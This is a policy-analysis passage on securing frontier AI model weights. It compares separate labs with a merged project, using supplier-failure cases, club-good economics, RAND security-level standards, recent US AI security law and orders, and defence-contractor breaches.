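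Bringing the tests in-house would not necessarily have prevented such mistakes. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found various misconfigurations there too, though none had compromised outside systems. Birman and Schneider expected a single, carefully prepared setup to reduce this kind of error. A merger would give one team responsibility for that setup, but if the merged project hired one outside evaluator, a mistake by that evaluator could still affect all of the country's frontier development.

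### CrowdStrike and Microsoft

A failure outside AI shows how a fault at one supplier can disrupt many organisations at once. On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software on Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

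CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff often had to repair crashed computers one by one, so recovery took days at some companies. This fits the economic finding that simultaneous failures take longer to repair. Computers running macOS or Linux did not crash.

Many of the affected organisations had tried to protect themselves by buying a respected security product. Its deep access to the computer allowed it to detect intruders, but also allowed a bad update to stop the whole machine. The CrowdStrike failure was an accident, but a saboteur who gained control of a similar supplier's updates could cause the same kind of failure on purpose. If every AI lab used that supplier, having five labs instead of one would give little protection against this.

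Staggering updates can limit the damage from a faulty or malicious one, even when every computer runs the same product. A supplier can send each update to a few computers first and check that they keep working, as CrowdStrike promised to do more carefully after its faulty update. Labs, or the separate sites of a merged project, could also install updates at different times. But delaying an update leaves known flaws open for longer, which increases exposure to ordinary attacks.

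In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service, according to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board. They had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign customers' login credentials. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems let the hackers use it to forge credentials for government and company email too. They read mail at 22 organisations, including the accounts of the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and stole about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

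If each of those organisations had run its own email server, hackers might well have found at least one easier to break into, since few of the organisations have as much security expertise as Microsoft. But the hackers would have had to break into the others separately, whereas the shared service let them use one stolen key for all of them. The board called the breach preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture, so a supplier's size and expertise did not guarantee careful work.

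The way the breach was discovered is a point in favour of sharing a supplier. In June 2023 the State Department noticed unusual activity in detailed logs that Microsoft then provided only to customers who paid extra. Its warning led Microsoft to shut the hackers out of every affected organisation. If each of 22 customers had a 5 percent chance of noticing a break-in within a month (an invented figure), the chance of at least one noticing would be about 68 percent. Labs with a common supplier could benefit in the same way if each could see the relevant logs and the first to notice something alerted the supplier.

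## Giving several labs the protections of one project

Labs that use the same cloud provider or encryption supplier already share some of the fixed costs of security without merging. If they could share most of these costs, the case for a merger would depend mainly on its other effects, such as giving thieves fewer targets.

### Which protections labs can share

A club good is something members can share without using it up, at least until the club becomes crowded, and that they can deny to outsiders. A private swimming pool is a typical example. In the economist James Buchanan's 1965 theory, the best size for a club balances the savings from splitting costs against the nuisance of crowding.

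Suppose n labs split a fixed cost of F equally, and each extra member costs every other member k in delays, complications or leaks. Each lab then bears

F/n + k·(n − 1)

This is lowest when n is close to √(F/k). If F is $2 billion and k is $80 million, the best club has five members, and each bears $720 million instead of $2 billion. If k is $500 million, the best club has only two. (These figures are illustrative.)

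Some protections become crowded much sooner than others. The table sorts them by judgement.

| Protection | How well labs can share it | What limits sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Standards, tested designs, audits of common software | Almost completely | Each lab must still install and maintain them |
| A state's threat to punish thieves | Almost completely | The state has to identify the thief |
| Secure buildings | Partly | Rivals need separate space and must keep their work apart |
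| Threat intelligence | Partly | Each extra recipient could leak the warning |
| Attention of counterintelligence officers | Least | An officer who is investigating one lab has less time for the others |

Published standards are strictly speaking public goods, because anyone can read them, including foreign labs.

In the earlier example, five labs paid 5 × 3 + 6 = $21 billion for security, and a merged project paid 3 + 6 = $9 billion. If the labs could share $2 billion of each lab's $3 billion fixed cost, they would pay 2 + (5 × 1) + 6 = $13 billion. That would save them $8 billion before the cost of cooperating, two-thirds of what a merger would save.

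Clubs usually exclude people who don't pay, but excluding a lab can harm the members. In the earlier group, four labs each have a 5 percent chance of theft and a fifth has a 40 percent chance. Suppose that a theft from any of them costs each strong lab $1 billion, because they all hold similar models. If joining the club cuts the weak lab's risk to 5 percent, the chance of at least one theft falls from 51 to 23 percent, which reduces the four strong labs' combined expected loss by about $1.1 billion. They should therefore be willing to let the weak lab in free, but if it knows this, it may refuse to pay even when it can afford to.

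### Shared standards

A list of security measures is among the easiest things for labs to share. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls, adapted from an existing US government catalogue. They are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and they address 31 of the most feasible ways of getting at model weights. RAND designed them to be introduced step by step within 6 to 12 months, so a lab that started when RAND published the list on 25 August 2026 would finish between February and August 2027.

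RAND paid for the research behind its list of 262 security controls from its own income and philanthropic gifts, so labs get the list free. Each lab still has to pay for equipment, staff and monitoring, which probably cost far more than writing the list did. A common list also makes labs easier to compare than their published policies do. An auditor could check every lab against the same controls and give each one evidence of how strict its rivals' security is.

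The SL5 Task Force is preparing the top level in a similar way. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group's mission as letting American labs "activate SL5 within 3-6 months of choosing to do so". The group brings together decision-makers and security engineers from the labs, national security officials, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. Besides its draft standard, it plans to produce a roadmap, working prototypes and proposals for joint research with the government.

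Those months don't include the years of preparation. Gekker and colleagues estimate that private investment could bring a lab to SL3 in about a year and to SL4 in two to three years. They think SL5 would take at least five years and active help from the national security community. The task force expects that, without a special effort, AI will probably automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

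Gekker and colleagues also say that SL5 requires measures "far beyond what private firms can provide". Their agenda for the field, published in July 2026, began with interviews with senior experts. At a workshop, 14 participants from industry, government and civil society refined and scored a list of priorities. Seven more experts judged how difficult each one would be. The researchers used these scores to rank the priorities by importance and cost-effectiveness. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Partnerships between government and labs ranked sixth for importance but were not among the ten most cost-effective.

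Individual specialists wrote the detailed sections after the experts' ranking, drawing on their own knowledge and research, so the experts did not vote on the claim about SL5. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, whose staff also helped design the interviews and workshop. The paper discloses that its recommendations on partnerships, standards and audits could expand the market for Irregular's services. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND asked reviewers with no financial interest in the recommendations to look for bias from these conflicts.

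RAND's 2024 report and Nevo's proposal reach conclusions about SL5 similar to those of Gekker and colleagues, but they are not independent confirmation, because Sella Nevo had a leading role in all three. Gekker and colleagues also give reasons that are more specific and easier to check, such as that a company can't give its own site classified protection. They recommend partnerships between the government and private labs, not a merger.

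### Warnings and secure sites

Labs could warn one another about intruders, much as the State Department's warning helped Microsoft's other customers. According to Gekker and colleagues, when one organisation discovers an attack, others often don't learn of it until it happens to them.

One proposal is a centre through which AI companies would exchange security warnings, as banks, energy companies and hospitals do through centres of their own. Competition law and fear of lawsuits could discourage companies from taking part. Labs would also rather read reports than file them, since a report may reveal a lab's weaknesses to its rivals. The centre could limit free riding by giving access only to labs that pay fees and contribute reports. It would need strong security, because its collection of the labs' unfixed flaws would be very useful to a thief.

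The government took a step in this direction with President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which calls for a "cybersecurity clearinghouse", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Sharing classified warnings is harder, because the people who receive them need clearances and the company may need a facility clearance, which is official permission to handle classified information. Gekker and colleagues suggest helping AI companies get these clearances. This would cost far less than new buildings, but each lab would need trained security officers to keep its clearance.

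The state could also do some research once and give every lab the results. Nevo wants the NSA and its partners to share their techniques for auditing code, and wants the Commerce Department to trace where AI hardware and software components come from.

Secure buildings are the most expensive item labs might share. Nevo wants the government to own them. Gekker and colleagues suggest starting with the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already protect nuclear material and secrets, and note that contracts for public-private partnerships often run for more than 20 years. A lab might hesitate to depend on one landlord for that long, especially if the landlord could favour a rival when space was short.

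A shared site could also lead to a merger. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies start with a pilot project, expand it gradually at heavily secured facilities, and finally absorb the remaining frontier projects. A government that has already paid for the buildings and vetted the staff would find that last step much easier than merging labs scattered around the country.

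### What US law requires

Labs that decline to join a club might still have to meet a legal minimum. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a policy that describes how they secure unreleased weights. Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that Illinois will go further from 1 January 2027, when it will require covered developers to adopt safeguards against theft of their weights, tampering and unauthorised access. The effect will depend on what the authorities accept as adequate, since even a lab at SL2 has safeguards.

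Federal measures in 2026 dealt more with what models can do than with how labs guard them. The June order established a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that it also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) relays a report that models would stay in high-security environments during this review, with detailed logs and limits on employees' access. That could protect the weights for up to a month, but not during the much longer development period. As of 13 October, the government had still not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

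On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under its four promises, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check these controls, hire an outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the work. The promises cover models that hack other systems but do not mention model theft, so a company could keep all four with security at SL2.

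The accord also has no common testing method or common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use those meetings to adopt RAND's controls.

Some proposals in Congress would make reviews mandatory. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the NSA review powerful models for dangerous abilities before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. These reviews would again test the model more than the lab's defences.

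Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes legal duties to maintain a security programme, test it regularly against outsiders and insiders, and report any theft of weights within 15 days. The duties would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These limits spare small companies the expense, but a start-up below them could have a frontier model and the weakest defences. Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists safety plans, outside reviews and incident reports among the bill's requirements, but does not mention a security programme.

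A binding standard may have a better chance in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and promise closer oversight of AI companies. But sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

Legislators would also need a way to enforce the standard. Belfield suggests letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they comply. Any frontier lab would have a strong reason to comply, since it can't train its next model without the chips. Regulators would have to watch only five to ten of the largest companies.

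### Software flaws that AI can find

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to search for flaws in their software. The project had about 50 partners by early June 2026, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. R&D World (2026) reports that the model flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws. Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

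Such tools could reduce security costs for every lab. When a partner repairs a widely used program, anyone who installs the new version benefits, including labs that never had access to Mythos. A lab that has such a tool can also examine its own code more cheaply. In the example of five labs, if AI cut the fixed cost of security from $3 billion to $1 billion, the labs' total bill would fall from $21 billion to $11 billion, and a merged project's from $9 billion to $7 billion. Merging would then save $4 billion instead of $12 billion.

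A real reduction would probably be smaller, because code is only one of the fixed costs. AI can't shield a building, and people still have to decide which repairs to make and check that they work. Attackers can also learn from a published repair where the flaw was, and exploit it against anyone who is slow to install the new version.

The developer of a model like Mythos can use it before anyone else. Under the June order's voluntary framework, the government may then get access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic first limited Mythos to a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies, then announced access for 150 more organisations on the day Trump signed the order. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial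 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), prioritises defending the government's own systems.

Leading labs are well placed in this queue. Google is a Glasswing partner although it competes with Anthropic, and OpenAI has its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. A small lab without a comparable model or an invitation may have to wait, which would widen the gap between the best-defended and worst-defended labs. The leading labs have a security reason to give a small lab early access if its model is nearly as good as theirs.

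### A common standard for defence contractors

The US Defense Department already applies common security rules to thousands of separate companies. Contractors that handle classified information need facility clearances, cleared staff and approved networks. DCSA, the agency that runs background checks, oversees about 10,000 of these contractors. Many other companies hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings, under less demanding rules.

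The theft of data on the F-35 fighter shows why the lower tier matters. In 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the aircraft's design and electronics, apparently through contractors' computers. It said they could not reach the most sensitive material, which was on computers without an internet connection. The strict rules for the most valuable secrets seem to have worked in this case, but much useful information outside them was poorly protected.

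A smaller theft followed in 2016. An intruder spent months in the network of an Australian aerospace company four levels down the supply chain and took about 30 gigabytes of unclassified data, including material on the F-35. The company had about 50 employees and one person looking after all its computers, and some of its internet-facing services still had default passwords.

The Defense Department gave its contractors until the end of 2017 to adopt 110 security controls for sensitive unclassified information, but it largely let them assess their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently apply the rules, including basic ones on passwords and multi-factor authentication. The department began requiring certification in new contracts only in November 2025, with outside assessors for many of the companies that hold such information.

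Cost makes the rules hard to apply to everyone. *Cost-Benefit Approach to Optimizing Security Precaution Adoption* notes that the department requires even small and medium-sized businesses, which accounted for a quarter of prime contracting in 2023, to implement every control. The expense conflicts with the department's aim of attracting innovative new suppliers. The department estimates that a three-year cycle of outside certification costs a small company about $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000, excluding the controls themselves. Most of that cost is fixed, so it takes up a much larger share of a small company's budget.

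A common standard should work better for frontier labs, because inspectors can visit five or ten companies far more easily than thousands, and the labs can afford the controls. Their suppliers are a harder problem, because a firm that labels training data or tests unreleased models may have as little security expertise as the Australian company did. Anthropic partly addresses this in its framework by asking evaluators and others with privileged access to protect that access in proportion to the damage a breach could cause.

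A merger would not stop data leaking through suppliers either. The F-35 was a single, state-backed programme with one lead contractor, Lockheed Martin, and it still lost data through companies further down the supply chain.

### What sharing leaves in place

Five labs that share standards and warnings still have five sets of weights to guard, and a thief can try to steal each one. The labs could move to one shared site, but a saboteur could then attack all five there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting into any given site, and that a thief who gets in has a separate 20 percent chance of defeating each weight enclave. A saboteur needs only to get into the site.

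| Arrangement | At least one lab's weights stolen | All frontier work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Five labs at five sites | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Five labs at two sites | 8.3% | 1% |
| Five labs at one site | 6.7% | 10% |
| One project at one site | 2% | 10% |

If all five labs share one site, a saboteur is as likely to stop the country's frontier work as if they had merged, but theft is still more than three times as likely. The labs could spend what they save on better outer defences. If that cut the chance of a break-in to 5 percent, it would halve the chances of both theft and a halt to frontier work at the shared site. But a merged project could afford the same defences and would still have only one enclave to protect.

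Sharing a site also wouldn't end the competition that discourages labs from slowing down for security, and it would put staff from rival labs inside the same security perimeter.

What labs should share therefore depends partly on the attacker. Labs that mainly fear sabotage could share designs, audits and warnings but keep their buildings far apart, though each would then need its own guards and shielding. Labs that mainly fear theft have more reason to share a well-guarded site, though the gain in the example is small unless they use the savings to strengthen the site.
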